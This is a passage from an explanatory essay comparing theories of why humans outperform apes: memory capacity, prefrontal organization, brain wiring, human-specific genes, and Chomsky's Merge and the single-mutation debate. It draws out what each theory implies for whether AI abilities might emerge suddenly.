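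Child development gives some support to the idea that greater mental capacity could produce new abilities. Children can typically handle one relation at a time by age one, two by age two, three by age five and four by age eleven. Among children aged three to five, the ability to handle several relations accounts for 80 percent of the age-related variation in scores on tests of whether they understand that someone else can hold a false belief. Those tests are the standard measure of insight into other minds, which has been proposed as the single ability that explains why humans are so much more capable than apes.

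However, the learner in this example knew how to pair and repeat from the start. Without an operation for repeating, extra memory would only have let it memorize longer lists. The model shows that a difference in capacity can give different abilities to two minds that share the same basic operations. The dispute is over whether apes and humans do share them.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to a theorem from the 1960s about computers with limited memory. Suppose a computer's working memory grows more slowly than log(log(n)), where n is the length of its input. In base 2, log(log(n)) is only about 4 for an input of a million symbols and about 5 for a trillion. Such a computer can recognize only "regular" patterns, which are those a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check. It could confirm that a string is abb repeated, but it could not check, for strings of any length,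 that a run of a's is followed by exactly as many b's, because that requires counting. Another theorem shows that computers with substantially more memory can solve more problems, while a change of design, such as a second memory tape, adds nothing to what a standard idealized computer can solve.

These theorems are suggestive, but they do not apply directly to brains because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Any real brain has a fixed amount of memory, so strictly speaking, humans and chimpanzees are both limited to regular patterns. The ABAB argument is a better guide because it deals with small, fixed memories.

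### Could ordinary brain growth cross a threshold?

Herculano-Houzel remarked that the benefits of more neurons might show "a thresholding effect", but did not propose a mechanism. Rodriguez and Granger propose one based on allometry in *The grammar of mammalian brain capacity* (2016). As mammal brains get bigger, the cortex grows faster than the structures beneath it, in a regular pattern that humans also follow. Rodriguez and Granger argue that this shift in proportions could create new abilities without any new kind of circuit.

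The argument begins with computer simulations of the loops that connect the cortex to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The simulated circuits grouped similar inputs into categories and chained the categories into sequences. When one region passes its output to the next, they produce sequences of categories of sequences, and so on. Mathematically, this is a grammar, a set of rules for expanding symbols into strings of other symbols, and it can describe sights and movements as well as sentences.

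A grammar's power depends on the memory available to it. A machine with no extra memory handles regular patterns. With a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first, the machine can match a's with b's by adding an item for each a and removing one for each b. Placing stacks inside stacks allows still more complex patterns, including those linguists find in human sentences.

Rodriguez and Granger suggest that the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, supplies the stack. Recordings from animals show it replaying recent events forward and backward, which resembles filling and emptying a stack. A larger cortex could nest one stack inside another by using the hippocampus repeatedly and holding each result while starting the next. On this account, brains must reach a certain size to handle human syntax. Beyond that size, each additional stack adds less, which Rodriguez and Granger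 think may help explain why human brains stopped growing and have shrunk slightly over the last 20,000 to 30,000 years.

They call this a conjecture, and much of it is untested. Replay is consistent with a stack but far from proof of one, and they have no measurements of how many stacks a given brain could nest. Elephants are also a problem because their much heavier brains should be well past the threshold. The account would have to use the number of cortical neurons instead of brain size to exclude them.

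Rodriguez and Granger rank an ordinary personal computer above the unaided human brain on this scale of grammars, but personal computers reached that level long before anyone thought them intelligent. So passing the threshold can't be enough for general intelligence, though it may be necessary for language.

### Chimpanzees with good memories

Some apes don't do badly on tests of short-term memory, which counts against the idea that apes fall short of humans because they cannot hold enough items in mind. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* describes how Inoue and Matsuzawa taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest test, five numerals appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Touching the squares at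 random would succeed once in 120 tries on average.

Nine university students did worse as the time got shorter. Ayumu, a young male chimpanzee, did about equally well at all three speeds and clearly beat the students at the two faster ones. His mother, Ai, scored below the students' average. Cantlon and Piantadosi discuss this line of research but don't mention that Ayumu beat the students. They write that chimpanzees were generally within the human range with five numerals, but that with six they got 65 percent correct while people got 80 percent.

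The comparison was uneven because the chimpanzees did ten sessions of 50 trials and each student did only one session. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) found that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice. Ayumu also had no clear advantage when the numerals stayed up longest. He may have been better at taking in a scene at a glance, rather than at holding more items in memory.

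Chimpanzees also did well on a less artificial test. In *Chimpanzees flexibly update working memory contents and show susceptibility to distraction*, 13 zoo chimpanzees searched containers for food and had to remember which ones they had already tried. The best remembered at least four items, and one remembered more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own*. In SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, Christoph Voelter, one of the researchers, compares their performance to that of seven-year-old children.

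In Cantlon and Piantadosi's model, patterns become learnable when a mind can hold about four or five items. Some chimpanzees can hold that many but still don't learn language or arithmetic as seven-year-olds do, which is awkward for the capacity theory. Cantlon and Piantadosi can reply that chimpanzees typically do much worse than people on memory tests. In a card-matching game, for instance, chimpanzees and macaques had trouble keeping track of even four cards, while people managed 12. Another possible reply is that the limit is on how many items a mind can relate to each other at once, not how many it can store. The second reply seems plausible, but it brings Cantlon and Piantadosi much closer to their main opponents.

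### Do humans reason about relations in a different way?

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue against Darwin that the human mind differs from other minds in kind. They think only humans reason systematically about relations, as a computer does when it applies one rule to any symbols that fit. Someone who understands "parent of" can apply it to people, elephants or companies, however different they look. If Penn and colleagues are right, a chimpanzee with a much bigger memory would still not reason this way.

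Cantlon and Piantadosi cite animals that seem to grasp relations. Crows can learn to match one pair of identical shapes with another, and one mismatched pair with another. Chimpanzees find such problems easier after learning tokens for "same" and "different". This evidence gives only limited support, because an animal could match the pairs by noticing how varied each one looks, without having an idea of sameness that it could apply to sounds or family ties.

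Better evidence comes from experiments on people. When psychologists give adults something extra to remember, their analogies become less abstract and rely more on the features of the objects being compared. So relational reasoning needs spare mental capacity, but no experiment has shown that extra capacity would be enough to produce it in an ape.

Several researchers replied to *Darwin's mistake*. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) finds the evidence for a gap convincing but asks whether external symbols, such as words, produce it. The chimpanzees with tokens fit that suggestion fairly well. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) thinks animals might develop more advanced relational thought if they had the experiences that prepare children for it. In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, Suddendorf (2008) attributes the apparent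 break to the extinction of all the species closest to us. If we could test *Homo erectus*, we might find that the apparent break is a series of small steps.

A fairer test of the two theories would use no more items than a chimpanzee can remember and vary only how the items relate. If chimpanzees failed whenever the relation became abstract, even with very little to remember, capacity would not be the explanation. On present evidence, greater capacity explains why people learn faster and remember more, and it probably contributes to their reasoning, though it may not be the whole cause.

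### What this would mean for AI

If capacity is what separates humans from apes, AI developers can enlarge a design that works, without having to discover a counterpart to grammar or the human prefrontal cortex. Cantlon and Piantadosi draw this parallel. They note that experts in speech recognition, chess and computer vision tried for years to build in specialized knowledge, but simpler methods with more computing power eventually did better. They also cite AI models that showed no real skill at certain tasks until they had billions of parameters, though they add that performance on other tasks improves smoothly with size.

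New abilities could therefore appear suddenly while the model grew smoothly. In the worked example, the learner's memory grew steadily, but it failed to continue the sequence at six letters and succeeded at nine. A forecaster who knew the length of the rule could have predicted this, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for designing an experiment or running a company.

One ability can improve suddenly without a sudden gain in general intelligence. Longer rules need more memory, so different abilities should appear at different levels of capacity, and their average could rise quite steadily. Many abilities would arrive together only if they all depended on the same threshold. Relating four items at once could be such a threshold, but the chimpanzees' memory scores are evidence against it. Handling nested stacks could be another, but computers passed that threshold long ago.

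The size of the human advantage also affects how suddenly we should expect AI to improve. Cantlon speaks of "small incremental changes in processing power", and she and Piantadosi put the human increase at a doubling, but some memory comparisons in their paper suggest a factor closer to 50. If doubling is enough, a developer could go from the equivalent of an ape to the equivalent of a human with one larger model. If it takes a factor of 50, there would probably be several models in between, and people would have a chance to see what those could do.

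## The case for a specialized prefrontal cortex and human-specific wiring

Some chimpanzees can remember about as many hiding places as a seven-year-old child, yet they don't learn arithmetic as the child does. Perhaps humans differ from chimpanzees less in how much they can hold in mind than in what they do with it. On this view, the decisive change was in how the human brain is organized, above all in the prefrontal cortex. That could also explain why humans are so much more capable than gorillas, even though humans have less than twice as many cortical neurons.

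### What planning and control add

People with damage to the prefrontal cortex can often speak fluently, recognize their friends and remember facts, but struggle to organize an ordinary day. In a standard test, patients have to work out the rule for sorting a pack of cards, such as by color. When the tester switches the rule to shape without saying so, many patients keep sorting by color, even though the tester tells them each time that they are wrong. They can still see the shapes but have trouble controlling which of their abilities to use.

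Better control could make all of a mind's other abilities more useful. Suppose a project takes 20 steps and a person gets each one right 90 percent of the time. The whole project will succeed about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). If the person also notices and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole project succeeds about 82 percent of the time (0.99^20). Long projects become practical even though the person is no more skilled at any of the steps.

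*Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition* (Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues, 2026) tested one ingredient of planning: the ability to predict how well you will do at something before you try it. Four macaques chose between two patches of moving dots, then indicated which way the dots in the chosen patch were moving. A correct answer on the first patch always earned juice, but the movement could be very hard to see. The second patch was easy, but a correct answer earned juice 10 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the number of dots. To choose well, a monkey had to compare its own chance of getting the first patch right with the odds of juice on the second.

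The monkeys managed this, though less well than 23 people did, and they were reliable only when the hard patch wasn't too difficult. The researchers then used ultrasound on three of the monkeys to disrupt area 45a, a part of the prefrontal cortex. These monkeys began to avoid the patch that depended on their own skill, even when it was the better bet, but they judged the dots' movement as well as before. Like the patients, they had impaired control but kept the underlying skill.

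In macaques, area 45a tracks the animal's own chances while a neighboring area tracks the odds set by the environment, and the two appear to compete. In people, a single region near the front of the prefrontal cortex seems to do both jobs. Its connections don't match those of any macaque area as closely as most other human prefrontal areas' connections do. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that it may combine features of the two macaque areas. If so, humans improved on a system that monkeys already had. The experiment included no apes, so the improvement might predate the split between humans and chimpanzees.

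### Is the human prefrontal cortex unusually large?

Around 1910 the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated that the prefrontal cortex makes up 29 percent of the surface of the human cortex, 17 percent of a chimpanzee's and 11.5 percent of a rhesus monkey's, figures that *The prefrontal cortex* still quotes. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* points out that in mammals with bigger brains, the prefrontal and parietal areas take up a larger share of the cortex, so Brodmann's figures don't settle whether evolution favored the prefrontal cortex in humans. The dispute is over whether the human prefrontal cortex is larger than this trend predicts.

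Several studies found that the frontal cortex is not disproportionately large in humans compared with the great apes. One of them, *Humans and great apes share a large frontal cortex* (Semendeferi et al., 2002), used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to scan 15 great apes, four lesser apes, five monkeys and ten humans. This was a larger sample than in any earlier study, according to Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human Intelligence Evolved*, and all the subjects were alive. The team suggested that humans might owe their advantage to particular areas within the frontal cortex, or to richer connections, rather than to its relative size.

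*Human frontal lobes are not relatively large* (Barton and Venditti, 2013) reanalyzed five data sets with methods that correct for shared ancestry. It found that the human frontal lobes, and specific regions within them, are as large as expected given the size of the rest of the brain. The frontal lobes grew quickly in human ancestors, but so did the rest of the brain. Relative to the rest of the brain, frontal cortex changed significantly faster on some other branches of the primate family tree.

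Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2016) counted neurons instead. In *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, they reported that the prefrontal region contains about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. They concluded that the human prefrontal cortex is distinctive only for its absolute number of neurons. Humans have 16 billion cortical neurons, so about 1.3 billion are prefrontal. If the same percentage holds for chimpanzees, they have about half a billion.

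Two later studies found expansion. Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017), in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*, compared the prefrontal cortex with areas that feed it information or carry out its decisions, such as the primary visual cortex and the frontal motor areas. Humans and great apes both had far more prefrontal cortex than the trend in other primates predicted. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, used MRI scans of 60 humans, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques. They measured the gray matter, which contains the bodies of the neurons, using three different boundaries for the prefrontal cortex, and the white matter using one:

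| Prefrontal share of | Humans | Chimpanzees | Macaques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray matter, wide boundary | 26% | not measured | 14% |
| Gray matter, narrow boundary | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| Gray matter, shortcut boundary | 15% | 14% | 10% |
| White matter, shortcut boundary | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The narrow boundary of the prefrontal cortex follows the layering of the cells. The wide one adds areas that lack this layering but seem to do similar work. The shortcut is to count everything in front of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibers that joins the two halves of the brain.

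### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about where the prefrontal cortex ends. Gabi and colleagues used the shortcut, which is easy to apply to any brain but leaves out a larger share of the prefrontal cortex in humans than in other primates. This bias is modest when the region is defined narrowly. By Donahue and colleagues' measurements, the shortcut then misses 26 percent of the region in humans, 20 percent in chimpanzees and 24 percent in macaques. With the wide boundary, it misses 41 percent in humans and 30 percent in macaques.

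The human figure taken alone depends much more on where the boundary is drawn. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites a study that found 34 percent of cortical neurons in the frontal lobe, and 85 percent of those in the prefrontal cortex. That makes 29 percent of all cortical neurons, more than three times the share Gabi and colleagues report. That study counted as prefrontal some areas that help prepare movements, which most researchers would not do.

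The result also depends on whether researchers measure tissue or count neurons. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* reports that, by the shortcut, the human prefrontal cortex has 10 percent of the cortex's gray matter but only 7.6 percent of its neurons. Prefrontal neurons are spread more thinly than those elsewhere in the cortex, which leaves more room for the branches and connections between them. In primates, they also have more elaborate branches than neurons in sensory areas. If human ancestors mainly gained connections, a count of neurons would not show the change.

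Finally, the answer depends on the comparison species. Gabi and colleagues studied seven other primates, none of them a great ape, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. Semendeferi's team compared humans mainly with great apes and found nothing unusual, whereas Smaers and colleagues compared both apes and humans with other primates and found that both stood out. These last two results are compatible. Smaers and colleagues date one burst of prefrontal growth to between 15 and 19 million years ago, in the common ancestors of all great apes. Chimpanzees inherited that growth too, so it can't explain why humans are more capable than they are. Smaers and colleagues also report a further expansion in the human line, relative to other parts of the cortex that combine information from several senses.

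The choice of comparison region matters as much, and Donahue and colleagues' averages can show how. Suppose prefrontal volume follows a power law,

prefrontal volume = a × (cortex volume)^k.

A chimpanzee's cortex has 3.90 times the gray matter of a macaque's (134 cubic centimeters to 34.4), and its narrowly defined prefrontal part has 5.27 times as much (23.2 to 4.4). The exponent k is therefore log(5.27)/log(3.90), or about 1.22. The human cortex, at 512 cubic centimeters, is 3.82 times as large as the chimpanzee's. If human ancestors just followed the same rule, the human prefrontal cortex should be

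23.2 × 3.82^1.22 ≈ 119 cubic centimeters.

The prefrontal share would then rise from 13 percent in macaques to 17 percent in chimpanzees and 23 percent in humans, without evolution favoring the region in any of them. The measured human volume is 105 cubic centimeters, or 21 percent, slightly less than the rule predicts.

The same data give quite a different result when the prefrontal cortex is compared with the primary visual cortex, which receives signals from the eyes. From macaque to chimpanzee, prefrontal volume increases roughly as the square of primary visual volume. On that trend, the human prefrontal cortex should be about 81 cubic centimeters, but it is actually 30 percent larger.

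A line through two species is weak evidence of a trend, and chimpanzees may be unusual. But the example shows how careful researchers can reach opposite conclusions from similar brains. Smaers and colleagues prefer to compare the prefrontal cortex with particular areas because sensory areas pass information to prefrontal ones, and a comparison with the whole cortex hides that relationship. However, the primary visual cortex grows unusually slowly as brains get bigger, so almost any other area looks large beside it. When they used the rest of the cortex as the baseline, the enlargement was clear in Brodmann's old data (p = 0.007) but just missed the usual threshold for significance for gray matter in their own data (p = 0.061). They say their data underestimate the human prefrontal cortex.

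In *Proportional versus relative size as metrics in human brain evolution*, Barton and Montgomery replied to Donahue and colleagues that nobody disputes that the prefrontal cortex is proportionally larger in humans. They argue that a region may need to take up a larger share of a bigger brain to do the same job. For example, long-distance signals may require larger cells and more white matter to arrive on time. Donahue and colleagues acknowledge that three species are too few to test whether humans depart from the primate scaling trend.

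Newer work has mostly confirmed the proportions but hasn't settled the argument. *A hierarchical framework for cortical and subcortical gray-matter parcellation* (2026) reports that the prefrontal cortex makes up 22 percent of all mapped gray matter in humans and 15 percent in macaques, counting regions beneath the cortex. In *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network*, Amano, Tanabe and Ogihara (2025) matched 39 brain regions across ten humans, ten chimpanzees and ten macaques. They divided each region's volume by whole-brain volume, which again gives a proportion and can't separate special selection from ordinary growth.

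On balance, the size studies don't establish that evolution singled out the prefrontal cortex after humans split from chimpanzees. People still have 4.5 times as much prefrontal gray matter as chimpanzees, and may plan better because of it. But if that tissue came automatically with a larger brain, any advantage it gives is a result of overall brain growth, and the case that human brains are organized differently has to depend on their wiring.

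### Evidence from connections and development

The best evidence for the size argument comes from white matter. Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer (2005), in *Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans*, studied 46 primates and found that humans differed most from the others in prefrontal white matter, with no significant difference in gray matter. Donahue and colleagues' figures also show more prefrontal white matter in humans than expected. The same kind of trend, drawn from macaques to chimpanzees, predicts about 41 cubic centimeters in humans, but the measured average is 52.

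Barton and Venditti think earlier claims of extra frontal white matter are mistaken. Even if the excess is real, it could have several causes. More fibers arriving from distant regions would suggest that the prefrontal cortex has more influence over the rest of the brain. Thicker fibers might only compensate for longer distances, as Barton and Montgomery suggest. MRI volumes can't distinguish between these causes.

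Another candidate is area 10, at the front of the brain. CARTA's *Frontal Lobe Size* notes that this area may have expanded especially in humans even if the frontal lobe as a whole did not. Semendeferi, Teffer and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial organization of neurons in the frontal pole sets humans apart*, measured the spacing of neurons in four regions of the cortex in all six living species of apes and humans, and found that area 10 distinguishes humans from great apes. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that area 10 has wider columns of cells in humans than in chimpanzees, and more of the tissue where neurons connect. This kind of difference fits the theory, but spacing doesn't show what the extra connections do.

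The most direct comparison of brain wiring between species is evidence against giving the prefrontal cortex the leading role. In *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025) used a kind of MRI that traces nerve fibers in 30 humans, 23 chimpanzees and eight macaques. They estimated how strongly each point on the cortex connects to each of 18 large fiber bundles that all three species have. They then searched the chimpanzee and macaque brains for the closest match to each human point. If even the closest match was poor, the human point had unusual connections.

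The biggest difference was in the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. The arcuate fascicle, a bundle of nerve fibers that people use for language among other things, connects strongly to the middle of the temporal lobe in humans but much less strongly in chimpanzees and macaques. Another difference was farther back, in a region that becomes active when people think about what others believe. In the lower part of the prefrontal cortex, chimpanzees already have some of the arcuate connections that macaques lack. Bryant and colleagues infer that evolution changed the prefrontal cortex first, in apes, and the temporal lobe later, in humans.

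One frontal area did differ sharply between humans and both other species. It lies toward the top of the frontal lobe, has unusually strong links to the parietal lobe, and is active during reasoning and working memory tasks, which fits the control theory well. Whether it counts as prefrontal also depends on where the boundary is drawn, because part of it is the frontal eye fields, which Donahue and colleagues exclude from even their wide definition.

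These maps are limited because the chimpanzees were all female and the method depends on rules for tracing each bundle that may not fit every species equally well. It is also risky to read too much into any single connection. *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans*, also from 2025, reports that the arcuate's link to one part of the prefrontal cortex is stronger in marmosets than in macaques, though strongest in humans. Marmosets are tiny monkeys with nothing like human language, so a stronger link there can't be enough to produce it.

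The human brain also takes much longer to mature. Smaers and colleagues report that in the prefrontal cortex, genes involved in synapses, the connections between neurons, are most active at about age five in humans but within a few months of birth in chimpanzees and macaques. The insulation of cortical nerve fibers is complete by sexual maturity in chimpanzees but continues well into the twenties in humans. Slower development gives experience more time to shape the connections, so some of what makes the adult human brain distinctive may come from what a child learns.

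Fossils of *Homo naledi*, an extinct relative of ours with a small brain, hint that brain organization can change separately from size. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* reports that the species' frontal lobe had changed shape from the ancestral pattern, even though its cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, was smaller relative to its cerebellum than ours is. But the inside of a skull preserves only the shape of the brain's surface, so the change is weak evidence of new wiring.

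### Genes that add neurons and genes that change connections

Geneticists have found several genes that exist only in humans, many of them incomplete copies of older genes. These genes could help determine whether brain size or brain organization explains human abilities, because a gene that adds neurons supports size, while one that changes how neurons connect supports organization.

The gene *ARHGAP11B* adds neurons by increasing the number of progenitors, the dividing cells that produce neurons before birth. *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes* dates the gene to about five million years ago, soon after the split from chimpanzees.

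The *NOTCH2NL* genes also add neurons. Egyes and Gokhman (2026) explain in *Duplicate, diversify, repeat* that humans have four of these genes, which interfere with the signals that control progenitors. The progenitors then copy themselves for longer before turning into neurons. The effect could be large, since one extra round of doubling would produce twice as many progenitors. A partner gene, *NBPF14*, works with one of the four to control the number of progenitors, according to *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*.

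*SRGAP2C*, on the other hand, changes the wiring. *The effect of human-specific genetic variants on neuronal spinogenesis* explains that *SRGAP2C* blocks the protein made by the gene it came from. This slows the maturation of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where neurons receive many of their signals, and leaves neurons with more spines. The gene could therefore be part of why human synapses develop so slowly.

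The evidence from the better-understood genes thus slightly favors scale over organization, since keeping progenitors dividing is not specific to the prefrontal cortex. But researchers don't yet know what the human-specific variants of at least six other genes do, and some of those genes affect dendritic spines. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, from 2026, finds that the NOTCH2NL family probably multiplied independently in chimpanzees and gorillas, so extra copies are not unique to humans. If these genes explain the difference between humans and other apes, it must be because of what the human versions do.

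### What a missing control system would mean for AI

If human ancestors already had good memories, sharp eyes and skilled hands, and lacked only a way to coordinate them, one new component could have produced a sudden gain. The same could happen with an AI system that had strong separate skills but poor control over them. In the 20-step example, error correction raised the success rate from 12 to 82 percent without making any step easier. A forecaster who tracked only performance on single steps would have had no warning. A better warning sign of a sudden gain would be a system that does well on each part of a long project but rarely completes the whole.

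The component would help less if the rest of the system were weak, because a system has to know a good deal about a task to recognize its own mistakes. So if the missing-component argument is right, we should expect a jump late in development.

The biology gives only limited support to the idea of one missing component. Macaques can predict their own performance to some extent, apes have some of the prefrontal connections that macaques lack, and the changes specific to humans include several in the temporal and parietal lobes. The long human childhood suggests that control has to develop together with the skills it coordinates. If the same is true of AI, a developer couldn't simply add a controller to a finished system and expect it to work.

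If the prefrontal cortex grew only because the whole brain did, larger AI models might also develop better control without anyone adding a component for it, and the forecast would be much the same as on the scale account. A separate control system could cause a jump only if developers improved everything else first and left control until last. They have good reason to work on control earlier, since even modest improvements in it would make a system more useful.

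## The case that language made the difference

The biggest difference that Bryant and colleagues found between human and chimpanzee brain wiring involved a fiber bundle that people use for language. That fits the idea that language was the decisive change, which people interpret in two ways. Some think language changed how individuals think, by letting them build complex ideas out of simple ones. Others think it mainly changed what groups can share, so that a discovery is no longer lost when the person who made it dies. A person who had language but never met anyone else would gain a great deal according to the first view and almost nothing according to the second.

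### One operation, one mutation

Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick defend an extreme version of the thinking view. They reduce human grammar to a single operation, Merge, which joins two elements into a new unit and can be applied to its own output. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014), in *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, a paper that Chomsky and Berwick co-wrote, show how it builds the end of the sentence "Guess what boys eat":

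- Merge(eat, what) gives {eat, what}
- Merge(boys, {eat, what}) gives {boys, {eat, what}}
- Merge(what, {boys, {eat, what}}) gives {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}

The second step joins a word to the result of the first. The third takes "what", which is already inside the structure, and joins it again on the outside. We pronounce only the outer "what", but we understand it in both places, as the question word and as the thing eaten. Languages often move words like this, and on Chomsky's theory it needs no extra rule. The sets have no order, and speakers put the words in order when they talk or sign.

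Merge has no obvious halfway version. If it could not apply to its own output, a person with 1,000 words could make about half a million pairs and nothing longer. Once it can, there is no longest sentence, because a speaker can always add "Mary knows" or "John thinks" to the front. A version that stopped after three rounds would need some way to count them, which would make it more complicated than the full version. Berwick and Chomsky conclude in their 2016 book that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield" (quoted in Martins and Boeckx, 2019, *Language evolution and complexity considerations*).

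They infer that a single mutation produced Merge. *The Social Origin of the Concept of Truth* quotes a passage in which Chomsky imagines the brain rewiring itself in one individual, whom he calls Prometheus. Prometheus had nobody to talk to, so Merge must at first have been useful for thinking. This is the most abrupt of the accounts of human ability, since the decisive change happens in a single birth, probably within the last 200,000 years.

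Bolhuis and colleagues add that a child from any population can learn any language, and they take this uniformity as a sign that language appeared recently and quickly. But it is weak evidence that language appeared quickly, because any trait that was complete before humans spread around the world, such as walking on two legs, would be just as uniform.

### How likely is a single mutation?

De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and worked out the odds. A helpful mutation has to occur, and then it has to spread from one carrier to everyone instead of dying out by bad luck. Let s be the advantage it gives in number of offspring, so that s = 0.1 means 10 percent more. In a population of 1,500, the chance that it spreads is about

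1 − e^(−2s/(2+s)).

The share of helpful mutations with an advantage of at least s is

e^(−30s).

Putting numbers into these formulas shows the problem for a single large mutation:

| Advantage in offspring | Helpful mutations at least this large | Chance that one of this size spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 100% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubled a person's offspring would spread easily but would almost never occur. When de Boer and colleagues simulated a total gain of 100 percent, it essentially never came from a single mutation. Their formulas imply that the average successful mutation adds about 6 percent, so a gain of that size takes around 15 mutations, usually including at least one that adds 10 percent or more.

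The evidence for the number 30 is weak. It comes from a small set of experiments on viruses, which gave values between 37 and 53. De Boer and colleagues lowered the value to 30 to avoid a bias against large mutations. Nobody has equivalent data for humans. If the right number were 3, about one helpful mutation in 20 would be large enough.

Chomsky's account is still compatible with the model if Merge gave its first carriers a smaller advantage. A mutation that gave them 10 percent more children, rather than twice as many, would be neither very rare nor very unlikely to spread, and its effects on science could have come much later. So the model counts heavily against a single mutation with an enormous immediate benefit, but much less against a single mutation in general.

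The idea that a single mutation produced Merge is hard to combine with the sharing view. If the benefit of Merge was conversation, the first carrier gained nothing from it, and de Boer and colleagues find that the mutation would then have been much less likely to spread.

### Does a simple operation need a simple origin?

Martins and Boeckx argue that Merge's simplicity and lack of an obvious halfway stage don't show that it arose from a single mutation. Merge describes what the language system computes, and a computation that is simple to describe may depend on complicated biology. Counting has no obvious halfway stage either, and that would be a poor reason to attribute it to one mutation. Martins and Boeckx know of no case in which a single mutation produced a new behavior.

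They also suggest that Merge could have evolved in two stages. Our ancestors might first have joined separate items, as in the first two steps above, and only later gained the ability to reuse part of a structure they had already built. Berwick and Chomsky (2019) reply in *All or nothing* that each of these restricted operations is more complicated than plain Merge, because it needs an extra rule about what it may join. This seems right as a matter of definition. But they also agree that an operation's simplicity does not determine how many evolutionary steps it took, and that many steps came before Merge. Given those concessions, the single mutation is a conjecture that needs genetic evidence.

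The ability could still have appeared suddenly. Suppose a brain needs ten changes before it can feed the output of Merge back into Merge, and the first nine spread because they were useful for something else. The tenth might be no more remarkable than the others, but grammar would appear with it. This threshold effect would not require a single mutation that created the whole ability.

Gradualists doubt that there was a sudden change in ability. *The language faculty that wasn't* (2015) argues that people handle nested sentences with general skills for learning sequences, which they extend one construction at a time. People can handle only limited nesting. "The rat the cat chased died" is easy to understand, but most people give up on "The rat the cat the dog bit chased died", which is just as grammatical. If we manage about two levels of nesting, it is easy to imagine an ancestor who managed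 one.

Chomsky's side would answer that the limit is in our memory, not our grammar, since we can work out the harder sentence with pencil and paper. That's a fair point about modern humans, but our ancestors had no writing, and natural selection could only act on sentences they could use. Some critics within Chomsky's tradition also think Merge combines too many properties. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* (2019) points out that joining exactly two items, repeating the operation without limit, and moving words are separable and could have separate evolutionary histories.

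### What FOXP2 shows

For a while, geneticists seemed to have found the kind of gene that a sudden origin of language would require. Fisher (2019) describes the family that led them to it, in which fifteen relatives across three generations had trouble with the rapid mouth movements of fluent speech and with producing and understanding language. All fifteen carried the same mutation in one copy of a gene called *FOXP2*. The gene's protein switches other genes on and off, and *Genomic Investigations of Spoken and Written Language Abilities* (2025) explains that the mutated version binds poorly to the DNA it normally controls.

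The human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee's by only two amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, but Neanderthals had the same two changes, so they are not evidence for a recent leap. Nor has later work supported early studies suggesting that natural selection had recently favored the human version. *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations* (Atkinson and colleagues, 2018) checked hundreds of genomes from around the world and traced the apparent sign of selection to the mix of people in the original sample. *Q&A: What is human language, when did it evolve and why should we care?* (2017) notes that modern humans regulate the gene differently from Neanderthals, so it could still have played some part after the two lineages split.

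The family shows that one faulty gene can badly disrupt speech and language, but not that one gene can create them. Chomsky and his co-authors don't rely on *FOXP2* anyway. In their 2015 reply to a critic, *Language: UG or Not to Be, That Is the Question*, they treat it as a gene for motor control that has no bearing on Merge.

Newer genetic work points more toward many small contributions to language. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (2025) reports that mice with the human version of another gene, NOVA1, make different calls. In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026) studied stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast in human ancestors. They found that variation in these regions is associated with how well people use spoken language, first in 350 people and then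 in more than 100,000 others. In the preprint, they date the rapid changes to before humans and Neanderthals split. This fits poorly with the idea that a mutation within the last 200,000 years produced Merge, although a test of spoken language measures much more than Merge.

### Nested brackets in people, monkeys and crows

If Merge is what separates humans from other animals, other animals should not be able to put one structure inside another of the same kind. *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues, 2020) tested this without words. Subjects saw four brackets scattered on a touchscreen or on cards, and learned to touch them in two orders, { ( ) } and { [ ] }. The test then showed them the two inner pairs together, a combination they had never seen, and accepted any answer.

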